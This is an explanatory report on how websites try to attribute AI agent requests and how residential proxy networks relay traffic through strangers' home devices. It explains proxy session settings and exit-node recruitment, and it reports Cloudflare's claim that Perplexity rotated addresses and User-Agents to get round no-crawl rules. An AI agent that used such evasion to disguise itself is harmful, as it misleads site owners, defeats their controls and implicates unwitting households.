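# Residential proxy networks and the attribution of AI agent actions on the web

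## What does a website learn about who sent a request?

A residential proxy is a service that relays its customers' internet traffic through devices on home internet connections, so a website receives each request from a household's connection rather than the customer's. An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which pages to open and what to click, usually because a person has asked it to find, book or buy something. An agent can use a residential proxy as easily as any other program.

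The combination makes attribution hard. Attribution means connecting an action on a website to the party responsible for it, and sites want it for ordinary reasons: to stop one abusive visitor without shutting out the neighbours, say, or to know whom to complain to. The web was never generous here. Web clients are unauthenticated by default, as Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) points out, and a server sees a request without seeing the person behind it. (Cloudflare is a company that delivers and filters traffic on behalf of a great many websites.)

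### One line in a log

A web server normally writes a line in a log for every request it answers. Here is an invented one from a hotel-booking site, in a common format with the visitor's cookie added at the end:

```
203.0.113.24 - - [12/Nov/2026:19:42:07 +0000]
"GET /search?city=Lisbon&nights=2 HTTP/1.1" 200 18211
"Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) AppleWebKit/537.36
(KHTML, like Gecko) Chrome/150.0.0.0 Safari/537.36"
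"session=8f2c61"
```

Someone searched for two nights in Lisbon, and the server returned a page of about 18 kilobytes. The rest of the log line contains evidence about who sent the request.

A website learns the internet protocol (IP) address that a request came from, and its server sends the reply there. An internet provider or hosting company assigns this address. A sender who made up an address would not receive the page, because it would go to somebody else. But a sender can pass the request through a proxy, a computer that forwards other people's requests under its own address. Many employers route their staff's browsing this way.

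Even without a proxy, many users may share one address. Internet providers short of addresses use carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), which puts many customers behind one public address. *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, reports that a single address may represent hundreds or even thousands of users because CGNAT, proxies and similar relays are widely used. This affects rate limits, which cap the number of requests a site accepts from one source in a given time, because sites commonly treat each address as one source. The usual workaround, which Cloudflare describes, is to set a higher limit for addresses that the site believes many people share. For example, a site that allows each visitor ten requests a second might allow a hundred from a shared address.

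A site can use the address in the log line to look up the network that owns it. Each large network has a public number, its autonomous system number (ASN), which shows whether a request came from, for example, a home internet provider or a data centre. A sender cannot write a false ASN into a request, but it can switch to another network. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of switching addresses, ASNs and User-Agent strings to hide its crawling.

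The long string beginning with "Mozilla" is the User-Agent, text in which the visiting software describes itself. The string above comes from Chrome, but it also names Mozilla, Safari and three other pieces of browser software (AppleWebKit, KHTML and Gecko) because browsers once imitated one another to get the right version of a page. Automated clients can identify themselves in the User-Agent, and OpenAI documents strings containing names such as "GPTBot" and "ChatGPT-User". But the sender controls the text completely, so any program can send those names or Chrome's string. Cloudflare notes that agents often send Chrome's, partly because no clear convention exists for announcing a semi-automated browser.

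The cookie is the only item here that the site itself creates. The server sends the browser a random value, and the browser returns it with each later request, so the site can link visits to each other, or to an account once the visitor logs in. A visitor can delete a cookie and a thief can copy one, but nobody can easily guess someone else's. A cookie is good evidence of which account a request belongs to, but much weaker evidence of which person or software was operating the browser.

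Besides the log, commercial bot filters examine how the connection was set up, how the browser draws a page and how the visitor behaves over time. These signals help with detection, but they don't solve the more basic problem that "who did this?" is a badly formed question.

### Which device, operator, user or model?

Someone who asks who sent a request may want to identify the device that sent it, the operator (the company or person in charge of the software), the user who gave the instruction, or the AI model that chose the action. Identifying one of these often doesn't identify any of the others.

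A website can learn about a visitor's device from its browser fingerprint, the set of settings, such as fonts and screen size, that a page's script can read. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded the fingerprints of seven browsing agents on a test website. On the same Mac, OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source tool Browser Use produced identical fingerprints, so a site could recognise the Mac from its fingerprint without knowing which of the three agents was running.

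A site's owner may know a request's operator but not which user or model is behind it. A request from ChatGPT-User may be on behalf of any ChatGPT user. The operator's name doesn't identify the model either. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) mention in passing, in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, that Microsoft's Copilot and DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai both use OpenAI's GPT. For their experiment, they built 20 websites about fictitious people and companies, gave every visitor a different set of invented details, and then asked chatbots about the sites to see whose details came back. Anthropic's Claude repeated details that the sites had given only to the crawler of Brave, a search engine. So a site's owner can identify a visitor correctly without knowing which company's product will use the page.

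The user behind a request may not be a single person. Nottingham (2026) distinguishes bots that act for one person from bots that act for a group, a corporation or a government, or for several constituencies at once. That paper, *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, is a now-expired draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. Even when a login points to one customer, it doesn't show whether she or her agent clicked the button.

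The model is the hardest to identify because an ordinary request doesn't include its name, but a site can try to infer it from behaviour. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models carry out research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon while a script recorded their clicks, scrolls, keypresses and pauses. They trained a classifier on the recordings to identify the model and measured it by F1, a score that penalises both missed sessions and wrong guesses. Scores for individual models ranged from 45% to 96%, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

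That result is impressive but limited, because every model in the main test used the same harness, the software that turns a model's decisions into clicks. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on one harness and tested it on another, accuracy fell to near chance. Training on both brought it back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier had learned to recognise pairings of model and harness, so a site would need labelled recordings of each pairing it wanted to identify. It would also have to know already that the visitor was an agent. Even then, the site would identify only the model, which many different operators may be renting.

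### Crawlers, cloud agents and local agents

How much a site can learn depends heavily on where the software runs and who directs it.

A crawler collects pages for its operator's own purposes. For example, OpenAI's GPTBot gathers material that may be used to train models, and Googlebot collects pages for Google's search index. A crawler's requests normally come from an IP address that belongs to the operator or to servers the operator rents.

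An agent acts on a user's instructions. In Lee's *The age of agents*, for example, a person tells an agent to book the best deal on a round trip to New York. A cloud agent browses from its operator's servers, so its requests reach the site from those servers' addresses. ChatGPT agent and Manus work this way, as do agents on Google's infrastructure, which visit sites under the name Google-Agent. Some developers rent remote browsers from firms such as Browserbase, in which case the address can be traced to the browser firm rather than directly to the company that built the agent.

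A local agent, such as Claude for Chrome or Perplexity's Comet, runs on the user's own device or in the user's own browser. The site sees the address of the user's home or office and typically an ordinary browser's User-Agent, so Wang and colleagues conclude that these two items cannot distinguish local agents from people. Local agents are also becoming standard in browsers. In *The Bot-or-Human Question Has Stopped Working*, Worley (2026) observes that Chrome and Edge can now click, fill in forms and move through a checkout for their users, and that device checks then give the same results as they would for a person. Worley is an executive at a fraud-prevention vendor and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the measurements by Wang and colleagues support the point about addresses and browser strings.

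Whether a visitor is a crawler or an agent affects whether it follows the site's rules. Many sites use a file, robots.txt, to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Google states that fetchers acting on a user's request generally ignore this file, and OpenAI states that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User. Since July 2026, Cloudflare's directory of bots has recorded who controls each bot. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining verified bot* that "direct" marks a single operator on its own infrastructure and "intermediary" marks a service that many end users can steer. A site that sees the "intermediary" label can at least tell that the operator's name doesn't fully identify who sent the request.

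### Checking a name against an address

Since anyone can copy a User-Agent, sites long ago began checking it against the address, which is harder to fake. The older method uses the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. Suppose a visitor calls itself Googlebot and arrives from 66.249.66.1, an address in Google's instructions. The site first does a reverse lookup to find the name for that address, and gets crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com. Then it does a forward lookup to find the address for that name, and gets 66.249.66.1 again, which confirms the visitor's claim.

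The second lookup catches impostors. Whoever controls an IP address can attach any name to it, including one ending in googlebot.com, but only Google can make a googlebot.com name point back to that address.

The other method is for the operator to publish a list of the addresses its bots use, so that sites can check a request's address against it. Google (2006) at first resisted doing this because its crawlers had changed addresses a couple of years earlier, and alerting all the site owners who had written the old ones into their settings was a "real hassle". It recommended the double lookup instead. Machine-readable lists have since made updating easier, and Google now offers both methods, the lookups for occasional checks and the lists for checking at scale. According to Rijo, Google began refreshing its lists daily instead of weekly in March 2025.

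In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) give an idea of how much such checks now affect access to websites. In October 2026 they requested pages from 4,705 popular sites, changing only the User-Agent. Sites that served a request labelled as Chrome refused the same request 21% of the time when it was labelled as ChatGPT-User, and 0.5% of the time when it was labelled as Firefox. They then used Anthropic's real fetcher, which identifies itself as Claude-User from a published address, to request 180 pages that had been refused to their imitation of it. The real fetcher received 77% of them. It also ran different software from the imitation, so the address may not fully explain the difference. Still, the simplest interpretation is that sites refused most of these pages to the imitation because its identity was unproven, not because they objected to Claude.

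Both methods have limitations. A company may launch a bot before publishing its list. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI did this with its advertising checker, though OpenAI has since published one. Nottingham notes that an operator on rented cloud servers loses any reputation it has built if it has to change addresses. Companies that share hosting may also share an address. A hostname in Google's domain doesn't guarantee that the request came from Google's software, because Google lists hostnames under googleusercontent.com for fetches by websites that its cloud customers run.

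More fundamentally, an address check can only confirm a visitor's claim about which operator it belongs to. It can't confirm an agent running on a user's own device, because no operator can publish a list of its users' home IP addresses. A program that presents itself as Chrome names no operator, so the site has nothing to look up. Cryptographic signatures deal with the problem of local agents by letting an operator prove its identity from any address, but they don't help when a visitor chooses not to identify itself.

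### The same hotel search, four ways

Suppose a woman in Leeds wants to book two nights in Lisbon on a site she has used before. She might search by hand, send a cloud agent such as Google-Agent, or use an agent in her own browser. She might also use an agent whose operator sends its traffic through a residential proxy. The proxy company's server, called the gateway, then passes the request to a device in a stranger's home, called the exit node, which sends it on to the site.

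| Who searches | Address and network | User-Agent | Cookie or login | What the site can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman herself | Her household's, from a home internet provider | Chrome | Her existing cookie, and her account if she is logged in | The account and the connection |
| A cloud agent | Google's, on a published list | Chrome's, with "Google-Agent" added | None of hers, unless she logs in through the agent | The operator |
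| A local agent in her browser | Her household's, from a home internet provider | Chrome | The same as when she searches by hand | The account and the connection |
| An agent behind a residential proxy | A stranger's household's, from a home internet provider | Typically Chrome | None, or a new one | A connection whose owner had no part in the search |

The model appears nowhere in the table. The cloud agent is the only automated visitor that the site can recognise from its log, and also the one whose customer it cannot identify, because the log shows only that Google's software sent the request. The local agent's log line matches the one the customer would have produced by hand, including the cookie, so the site can identify her but has no sign that an agent was involved.

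When an AI agent searches for a hotel in Lisbon through a residential proxy, the website sees a home connection, perhaps in Manchester, and an ordinary browser. This is worse than uninformative, because it misleads the site about who sent the request. If the site blocks that address, it blocks a household that never made the search, while the agent's next request can come from another home.

Martin (2025), on a mailing list for network operators, quoted Dan Lowe's description of bulk traffic with these properties. The requests came from at least tens of thousands of addresses and carried plausible, randomised User-Agents. Each address made one request and never returned. Lowe did not say what kind of relay the requests came through, and could find nothing in them to filter on. The remedy was to put 99% of the site behind a login.

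## How does a residential proxy hide where a request comes from?

The traffic Lowe described looked like many visitors each making one request and leaving. One customer of a residential proxy company could produce the same pattern from a single computer, because the company's gateway can send each request through a different home's internet connection.

### One request, there and back

Take the agent that is looking for two nights in Lisbon for the woman in Leeds, and suppose that its operator has an account with a proxy company. The search then goes like this:

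1. The agent's browser connects to the company's gateway, logs in with the operator's username and password, and asks for a connection to the hotel site.
2. The gateway picks an exit node, say a television in Manchester, and instructs it to connect to the site.
3. The television opens the connection. From then on it copies whatever arrives from the gateway to the site, and whatever arrives from the site to the gateway.
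4. The browser sends the search along this chain. The site receives a request from Manchester and replies to Manchester.
5. The television passes the reply to the gateway, which passes it to the agent.

Either the gateway or the exit node can look up the hotel site's IP address. According to *Resident Evil* (Mi, Feng and colleagues, 2019), the first large study of these networks, this might matter to a customer because the site's own DNS server can see which resolver (the server that does lookups for a network) sent the query. A resolver in the wrong place could expose the customer. The exit node did the lookup at four of the five companies the study tested. The fifth, Luminati, let the customer choose.

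The television can relay all this without reading it because most sites now use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. At the start of a connection, the browser and the site exchange messages from which each can compute the same secret key, although someone who copies the messages cannot. The television could try to impersonate the hotel site and agree a key of its own with the browser. But it would need a certificate proving that it was the site, and without one the browser would normally break off the connection. To forward the data, the television needs only the site's name and a port number. (If a site doesn't use encryption, the gateway and the television can read everything. Some proxy companies also sell a service that fetches pages for the customer, and then the company sees the pages.)

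| Who | Knows the customer? | Knows the household's address? | Knows which site? | Can read the search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy company | Yes: the account and the address it connects from | Yes | Yes | No |
| The television in Manchester | No, only the proxy company's server | Yes | Yes | No |
| The household's internet provider | No | Yes | Usually | No |
| The hotel site | No, unless the agent logs in | Yes | Yes | Yes |

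So only the proxy company has the information to link the operator's account to a request from Manchester at 19:42. Whether it keeps that information, and whether the account is in a real name, depends on the company. IAPS Security, one of the firms that Mi and colleagues bought from, accepted Bitcoin and did no background checks. Even a perfect record would identify only the agent's operator, so an investigator would also need the operator's records to learn that the search was for a woman in Leeds.

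### Choosing an exit node

The operator can specify what sort of exit node it wants, often by adding settings to the username, as in this invented example: `agentco-country-gb-city-manchester-session-4471`.

The session number determines how long the operator keeps the same exit node. In a rotating session, the gateway changes exit nodes after every request, which suits someone copying a million product pages. In a fixed or "sticky" session, the gateway keeps one exit node for a set time or for as long as it can. An agent that logs in and pays needs a fixed session, because an account that appeared to move from Manchester to Mumbai between two clicks would look stolen. Four of the five companies that Mi and colleagues tested let customers switch between session types by changing the session number.

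A sticky session can't last indefinitely, because the exit node is somebody's phone or television, which may go offline. Mi and colleagues checked addresses every 30 seconds and found that 90% of them relayed traffic for less than 15 minutes.

The country and city settings work because commercial databases list a rough location for each home IP address. Oxylabs's sales page, *Buy Fast Residential Proxies*, advertises city-level targeting and more than 175 million addresses. If a hotel site charges different prices in different countries, an agent using the Manchester television as its proxy will probably see the British prices.

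Companies that sell residential proxies usually sell data-centre and mobile proxies too. A data-centre proxy sends traffic through a rented server, and a site can tell from the ASN that the address belongs to a hosting company. A mobile proxy sends traffic through a phone's cellular connection. Many people often share that connection's address through CGNAT, so blocking it blocks them too. The same phone can be a residential proxy when it uses its owner's home Wi-Fi and a mobile proxy when it uses cellular data.

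An ISP proxy is a server, usually in a data centre, that uses an address rented from a consumer internet provider. A site that looks up the address's network finds a home internet provider, even though no household is involved. The address can stay the same for months. Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* lists bulk renting from internet providers among the more legitimate ways to get residential addresses.

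### Reaching a device behind a home router

Home routers normally reject connections that start from outside, so the gateway can't open a connection to a television in Manchester. Software on the television has to connect outwards first, then either wait for requests to relay or check for them regularly.

The proxy program on a home device generally connects to a different server from the one customers use. Using a security company's logs of suspicious programs on people's computers, Mi and colleagues found a second layer of backend gateways that customers never saw. Antivirus services had flagged some of these backend gateways as malicious, while all the customer-facing gateways had clean records. A company that keeps the two kinds of gateway separate can lose a backend server without losing the address its customers rely on.

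Google's threat researchers described a more elaborate version in January 2026, when Google took down domains belonging to IPIDEA, a Chinese proxy company. According to The Hacker News (2026), IPIDEA controlled devices through two tiers of servers. A device first sent diagnostic information to a Tier One server and got back a list of Tier Two addresses, then polled a Tier Two server for tasks. Each task specified a destination and a connection, and the device connected to that destination and forwarded the customer's data unmodified. Google counted about 7,400 Tier Two servers.

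Devices fetched a fresh list of Tier Two servers from Tier One, so IPIDEA could add or drop those servers without updating the software on the devices. This also made Tier One the weak point, because a device that couldn't reach it couldn't get a new list.

Networks that ask for consent have a similar design. Include Security's *The Smart TV in Your Living Room Is a Node* (2026) examines a software development kit (SDK) from Bright Data, formerly Luminati. An SDK is a package of code that developers build into their own apps. For the report, an independent researcher called Buchodi reverse-engineered the iPhone version and captured 30 days of traffic from devices running apps that contained the SDK. When such an app starts, the SDK downloads its settings from one server and opens a lasting connection to another. The second server requests details including the device's battery level, network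 type and processor load. If these are satisfactory, the server can start sending relay jobs.

*Exit Signs* (van Rijswijk-Deij, 2026) makes a broader comparison, covering the exit-node software of 17 providers. Ten of the providers assigned backend servers on request, five of them only to software that had authenticated itself. The study imitated the software for eight months and collected 3,900 backend addresses. The owner of a network can look for devices that connect to these addresses, but they don't help the hotel site, which sees only the television's address.

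### How homes join

Mi and colleagues had to infer much of this from outside. In 2017 they bought service from five companies and sent 62 million labelled requests through it to their own web servers, which recorded 6.18 million different addresses. A classifier marked 95% of these as residential. The companies claimed that people had joined willingly, but only Luminati openly recruited anyone. The researchers also probed the devices behind the addresses and identified about 547,000, including 237,000 routers, webcams, video recorders, printers and similar devices.

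Few people would knowingly offer a printer as a proxy, so Mi and colleagues concluded that somebody had probably compromised at least some of the 237,000 devices. But the number is weaker evidence of compromise than it looks, because more than two-thirds of the devices were routers and similar equipment, and a router may only be passing on traffic from a laptop that runs the proxy software.

Researchers have since examined much more of the software and found that homes join these networks in more ways than by volunteering or through a hacked printer.

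Some people sell their bandwidth knowingly. Silent Push's *How Peer2Profit and Astroproxy Turn Your Bandwidth Into Someone Else's Product* describes how Peer2Profit pays people to share their connections and Astroproxy resells the capacity at a large markup. Users install the app through official channels and consent, so there is generally no reason for antivirus software to flag it.

Other people get the proxy along with an app they wanted. A proxy company pays developers to put its kit in a game or a screensaver, so they can make money from users who pay nothing. IPIDEA had four such kits and paid developers for each download. Proxy companies now favour televisions because they stay plugged in and connected. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the security firm Spur found proxy kits in more than 42% of the apps available for LG televisions and more than a quarter of those for Samsung televisions.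 These figures don't show how many televisions run the kits, since many apps in any store have hardly any users. Still, LG said in July 2026 that it would suspend apps that kept the kits.

Free virtual private networks (VPNs) are another source of exit nodes. People install a VPN to send their traffic through someone else's address, but some free VPNs also send strangers' traffic through the user's address. In 2017, Luminati got exit nodes this way from users of Hola, a free VPN. Hola's users could at least learn of this exchange from Luminati's recruitment page. Google's threat researchers found that two VPNs IPIDEA controlled, Galleon VPN and Radish VPN, also enrolled their users' devices.

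Finally, the device's owner may never have agreed to run proxy software. Some off-brand Android streaming boxes come with it already installed. *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) also lists knock-off digital picture frames, browser extensions and pirated video games as carriers. Google found 3,075 Windows programs that contacted IPIDEA's Tier One servers, some of which posed as Windows Update. IPIDEA did not distribute those programs directly.

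Nobody has a good count of how many homes joined proxy networks by each route. Users may not know about the proxy software even when they installed it themselves. In *Exit Signs*, van Rijswijk-Deij matched the backend addresses against traffic records from a national research and education network, and found exit nodes at about 80% of the connected institutions. The traffic rose and fell with the week and the academic term, which suggests that most of the devices were personal. Of 72 institutions that received a warning, 47 replied. Some had traced the proxy to software bundled with another program, or to a browser profile that had copied an extension or other add-on between the user's machines.

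The security company Gen Digital looked for software from 18 proxy providers in data from the Windows computers it protects (Corrons and Rubín, 2026, *Your IP, Their Traffic*). It estimated 1.47 million active users for Bright Data's software, 664,000 for Hola's and 474,000 for NetNut's, another large provider. Those three made up about 94% of the total. India had the most users, at roughly 294,000, and the United States came tenth with 56,000. The count leaves out phones, televisions, routers and kits inside other apps, so it misses most of the routes described above.

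These figures are far smaller than those proxy companies advertise, partly because the companies count addresses rather than devices. A home's address can change many times in a year, and each new one adds to the total. Luminati claimed 30 million addresses in 2017. Mi and colleagues saw 4 million of them in about five weeks, and warned that even a count of observed addresses was only an upper limit on the number of devices.

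### What does the household agree to?

Corrons and Rubín also surveyed consumers in the United States. Only 8.8% correctly identified how residential proxies work, while 17.2% said they were using an app that rewarded them for sharing bandwidth. After an explanation, 76.5% said they would be concerned about strangers' traffic passing through their home connection. Those answers are hard to reconcile with widespread informed consent, although a quiz about a technical term doesn't test whether people understood a particular consent screen.

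Bright Data asks device owners for permission to use their connections. Its screen in Petflix, an app for Roku televisions, offered fewer ads in return for "occasionally" using the device's address to download public web data. Include Security compared this kind of wording with the settings of Bright Data's software kit, which anyone could download. The settings allowed up to 200 GB of relayed traffic a month over Wi-Fi. They also counted a device as "idle" while its owner was looking at the screen or talking on the phone, as long as the battery, processor and memory were within limits. On iPhones, the relay connection bypassed any VPN the user had turned on.

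Bright Data replied in Techopedia's *Smart Televisions Loan Residential Bandwidth to AI Data-Scraping Projects*, agreeing that the kit routes traffic through users' connections. It said that 200 GB was a theoretical maximum, that the average was 50 MB a day, and that only three devices had passed 100 GB in the previous 30 days. It also said that the Roku version was long out of use. It called the VPN behaviour a bug and promised that the kit would disconnect whenever a VPN was running.

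Bright Data's reply on bandwidth is persuasive if its figures are right, but its reply on idleness is less persuasive. The company said that the kit works only when a device is idle, plugged in and on Wi-Fi, but the settings that Include Security published allow relaying on battery power down to 20%, and down to 1% in Uzbekistan and Oman. On the VPN, Bright Data argued that it had nothing to gain because VPN routes are worthless to a network that sells residential ones, but that is also a reason to go around the VPN.

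Include Security's evidence also has a gap, because the title is about televisions but the software that Buchodi took apart was for iPhones. The settings file names partner companies, including several in the television business, but Include Security acknowledges that a name there doesn't prove that any current app contains the kit.

Bright Data says that users are opted out by default. By its account, a separate screen names the company and offers two clearly labelled buttons, people who decline can still use the app, and the screen never appears if parental controls are on. It also cites an audit by the accounting firm PwC. According to KrebsOnSecurity, Spur objects that a single prompt in a television app gives people no continuing control, and that the person holding the remote may be a child. However the screen is designed, one person's choice also affects everyone else in the house,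 because they share an IP address.

Bright Data's users see a disclosure screen, but Paganini (2026) reports in *Google targets IPIDEA in crackdown on global residential proxy networks* that many of the apps carrying IPIDEA's software development kits disclosed nothing about the proxy. IPIDEA's spokesperson admitted to "relatively aggressive market expansion strategies" but said the company opposed illegal conduct.

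### Many brands, shared homes

A customer who can't get past one company's checks may be able to rent the same home internet connections from another. Mi and colleagues came across an example when they paid IAPS Security to relay their requests, which went out through Hola users' computers, part of Luminati's network. IAPS was evidently a reseller, and it didn't check its customers, although Luminati did.

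Sharing networks now appears to be normal among residential proxy providers, though in 2017 it showed up only as a few suspicious pairings. IPIDEA ran at least 13 proxy and VPN brands, and its four software development kits used the same pool of Tier Two servers. NetNut let other companies sell its network under their own names, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026). The security firm Synthient observed devices in a single botnet, Popa, carrying traffic for both IPIDEA and NetNut.

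IPinfo, which sells proxy detection, monitors more than 110 proxy networks. Its *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* reports that 46% of all residential proxy addresses appeared at more than one provider simultaneously, as did about nine in ten of IPIDEA's addresses. Some of this overlap may be accidental, because two phones behind the same CGNAT address, or two apps on one television, can belong to different networks without any deal between the companies. Mi and colleagues had the same problem, so they counted an address as shared only if they found it at both providers within the same hour. But coincidence is a poor explanation for the IPIDEA figure, especially since Google has documented the reselling agreements.

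Reselling also splits the record that links a customer to a request. The reseller knows who paid, while the network's owner knows which television in Manchester carried the search but may know only that the request came from the reseller. Someone tracing the request would need both companies to have kept logs that can be matched. The chain can also change at short notice. Google's researchers observed that when a proxy company loses many of its own devices, it starts buying capacity from its competitors.

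## Who uses residential proxies, and how much of the traffic is AI?

When access to a proxy network is resold, even the network's owner may not know who the customers are. Most public evidence about them comes from outsiders who can see part of the traffic, and most of these outsiders sell protection against it.

Some customers use residential proxies for ordinary commercial reasons. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) mentions price comparison and sales intelligence, and Muncaster (2026), in *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services*, adds checking advertisements and testing how a website behaves in different places. These customers all want to see what a household would see. A hotel chain may not be able to find out from its own servers what a booking site charges people in Manchester, because the site may block connections from data centres or show them different prices. An advertiser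 checking whether its advertisements appear in Manchester has the same problem.

Researchers who study censorship have a similar need, because a page that a country's internet providers block may still load from a university abroad. But when they use a residential proxy, the request for the blocked page comes from somebody's home, and that person could get into trouble for it.

Some proxy companies check who their customers are. According to KrebsOnSecurity, even Spur, which tracks proxy networks and disagrees with the big companies about their size, acknowledges that Bright Data and Oxylabs hold video calls with all their customers and forbid them to resell access. But the best-known measurements don't show how much proxy traffic is lawful, because they count attackers, devices or addresses.

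### Counting attackers, devices and addresses

In one week of January 2026, Google saw more than 550 of the threat groups it tracks using IPIDEA's exit nodes, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* (2026). Google said these included groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. Some were breaking into companies' online services, and some were password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts.

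Google's count of attacker groups is good evidence that many kinds of attackers found IPIDEA useful. It doesn't show what fraction of IPIDEA's traffic they sent, because Google was looking for attackers and didn't publish a count of other users. Some of the groups may have rented the same addresses through another company, and Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026) includes Google's warning that such overlaps make attribution difficult. Google also has a commercial interest in fighting proxy abuse, because it sells threat intelligence and its advertising business is a target of fraud through proxies.

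GreyNoise (2026), which sells threat intelligence, recorded about 4 billion malicious sessions at its sensors over 90 days. Home connections made up 39% of the source addresses and 22% of the sessions. GreyNoise found both proxy exit nodes and worm-infected routers among those home addresses, so residential proxies account for an unknown part of the 39%. Imperva, which sells bot protection, reports that 21% of bot attacks came through residential proxies, a figure that MPA's *The Criminal Infrastructure Hiding in Plain Sight* repeats.

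Infoblox, a DNS security company, looked for proxy software inside its customers' networks. A device running this software has to look up the proxy company's server before connecting to it, and Infoblox's resolvers do the lookups for its customers. Sundvall and Brunsdon (2026) found that over 65% of Infoblox's cloud customers had looked up domains used to reach or run residential proxy networks in 2026. Monthly lookups rose from nearly 400 billion in January 2025 to over 500 billion in April 2026.

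The 65% should probably alarm a network administrator, but one television in a meeting room is enough to include a company with 20,000 staff in that figure. The number of lookups doesn't reliably indicate how much traffic is relayed, since a program may check in with its server all day and have nothing to relay. The number of lookups would also rise if Infoblox gained customers. The lookups can't be used to identify the people renting the connections.

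An anomaly in the data is another reason for caution. On 23 January, five days before Google announced its action against IPIDEA, the number of Infoblox customers looking up one IPIDEA domain jumped by more than 265%. Sundvall and Brunsdon asked several experts why, and none of them knew.

The largest estimate for the United States, from the Digital Citizens Alliance (2026), is that 20 million or more American connections end up in proxy services each year. The Alliance is a non-profit campaign group that worked with an investigation firm, risk3sixty. According to Muncaster, the investigators examined seven providers and tracked 26 million residential addresses over 30 days, nearly half of which appeared at more than one provider. The Alliance released the estimate to launch a consumer awareness campaign, so it had a reason to want a large number, and risk3sixty is in the security business.

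Gen Digital put the number of users in the United States at 56,000, but included only Windows computers. Estimates differ by a factor of more than 300 depending on what is counted.

The Alliance also reported that 85% of the connections it analysed had fraud flags. The share of traffic that was fraudulent may be lower, because a flag applies to everyone using the same address. If a hundred customers share a household's address and one of them tests stolen passwords, the other 99 are flagged too.

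Outside estimates of a proxy network's size can be higher or lower than the proxy company's own account. Spur told KrebsOnSecurity that it had seen 250 million residential proxy addresses in 90 days, with the largest share at Bright Data. Bright Data called Spur's estimate of its network dramatically overstated and suggested that someone was passing off other addresses as Bright Data's. iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem* reports that IPIDEA advertised nearly 900,000 proxies in Australia alone. Synthient, which sells proxy detection, saw about 51,000 IPIDEA addresses in Australia and New Zealand together in a week.

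### Is AI behind the demand?

Several people who watch this market closely think AI is driving demand for residential proxies. Andrew Morris, the founder of GreyNoise, said that AI content scrapers "have massively driven up demand for these networks". Sundvall and Brunsdon call AI training a major driver of demand. Riley Kilmer, a co-founder of Spur, told KrebsOnSecurity that scrapers collecting content for language models turn to residential proxies when a site puts its content behind a login or an app.

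AI companies have a plausible reason to use residential proxies. They want fresh pages, sites respond by blocking data-centre addresses, and a home address gets around the block. Bright Data and Oxylabs both advertise their networks for gathering AI training data. According to iTnews, Olostep sells crawling to AI companies for $9 to $399 a month and separately offers app developers a kit, Mellowtel, that turns their users' devices into exit nodes.

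Advertising shows which customers a company hopes to attract, though, and Morris's remark accompanied a study that measured attacks, not scraping. The most concrete evidence comes from Synthient's founder, Ben Brundage, who told KrebsOnSecurity about a proxy seller aggressively offering cheap bandwidth to scraping companies. The seller's IP addresses matched one for one those he had already linked to Aisuru, a botnet of hacked routers and cameras. Brundage didn't name any AI company as a buyer.

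Synthient's *Who Are The Victims of Residential Proxies?* calls the claims about AI demand "overstated" and accuses proxy companies of using AI to clean up their image. Synthient collects outbound traffic from the software on exit nodes, and its analysis mostly covers Popa, the botnet that carried traffic for both IPIDEA and NetNut. In May 2026, Synthient saw residential proxies contact about 9.2 million domains and subdomains. Most of these received very little traffic, and most of the traffic went to valuable targets such as Ticketmaster, Google and Walmart.

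Some of the traffic was clearly abusive. The third most common port for Popa's outgoing traffic, after the two used for web pages, was 5555, which developers use to control Android devices remotely. Attackers use it to break into poorly secured TV boxes, and collecting training data doesn't require it. In February, the top destinations for traffic from one of IPIDEA's software kits suggested advertising fraud, attacks on other devices in the household and attempts to log in to Comcast email accounts.

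The rest is harder to classify because encryption usually hides the request from the exit node, and the destination alone doesn't show whether someone is copying videos to train a model or stealing subscriptions. Video streaming and media made up 41% of the domains that Popa's traffic targeted, and Synthient infers "with moderate confidence" that much of this was a mix of scraping, botting and credential stuffing (trying stolen usernames and passwords). But AI companies would also be paying for scraping. Synthient's conclusion that most of the traffic is abuse therefore depends partly on inference, and the company sells a remedy for that abuse.

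Synthient also concedes that AI brings significant revenue into the business, and earlier in 2026 Brundage told iTnews that AI "definitely seems to be driving demand". Brundage's comment is about growth, and AI could account for most of the market's growth while remaining a small part of the whole.

The choice of unit matters as well. Suppose a network has only two customers, one copying pages for an AI company and the other testing stolen passwords, and charges both $2 a gigabyte. The numbers are invented:

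| | AI scraper | Password tester |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1 million pages | 20 million login attempts |
| Data per request | 2 MB | 5 KB |
| Total data | 2,000 GB | 100 GB |
| Payment | $4,000 | $200 |
| Share of requests | 5% | 95% |
| Share of data and revenue | 95% | 5% |

AI's apparent share of a proxy company's business depends on whether one counts revenue, requests or domains. AI could bring in nearly all of the company's revenue even if nearly all of its requests were part of an attack. Counting domains would give another answer, since the AI scraper might have copied a single enormous site.

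The networks differ too. Synthient concentrates on providers it considers high-risk, and criminals are likely to use a botnet. An AI company with a legal department would presumably rather buy from a seller that holds video calls with its customers, and we can't infer what goes through that seller's network from Popa's traffic. However, a contractor who scrapes for the AI company may buy from whichever reseller is cheapest. Synthient also acknowledges that one large client can change the mix of traffic from month to month.

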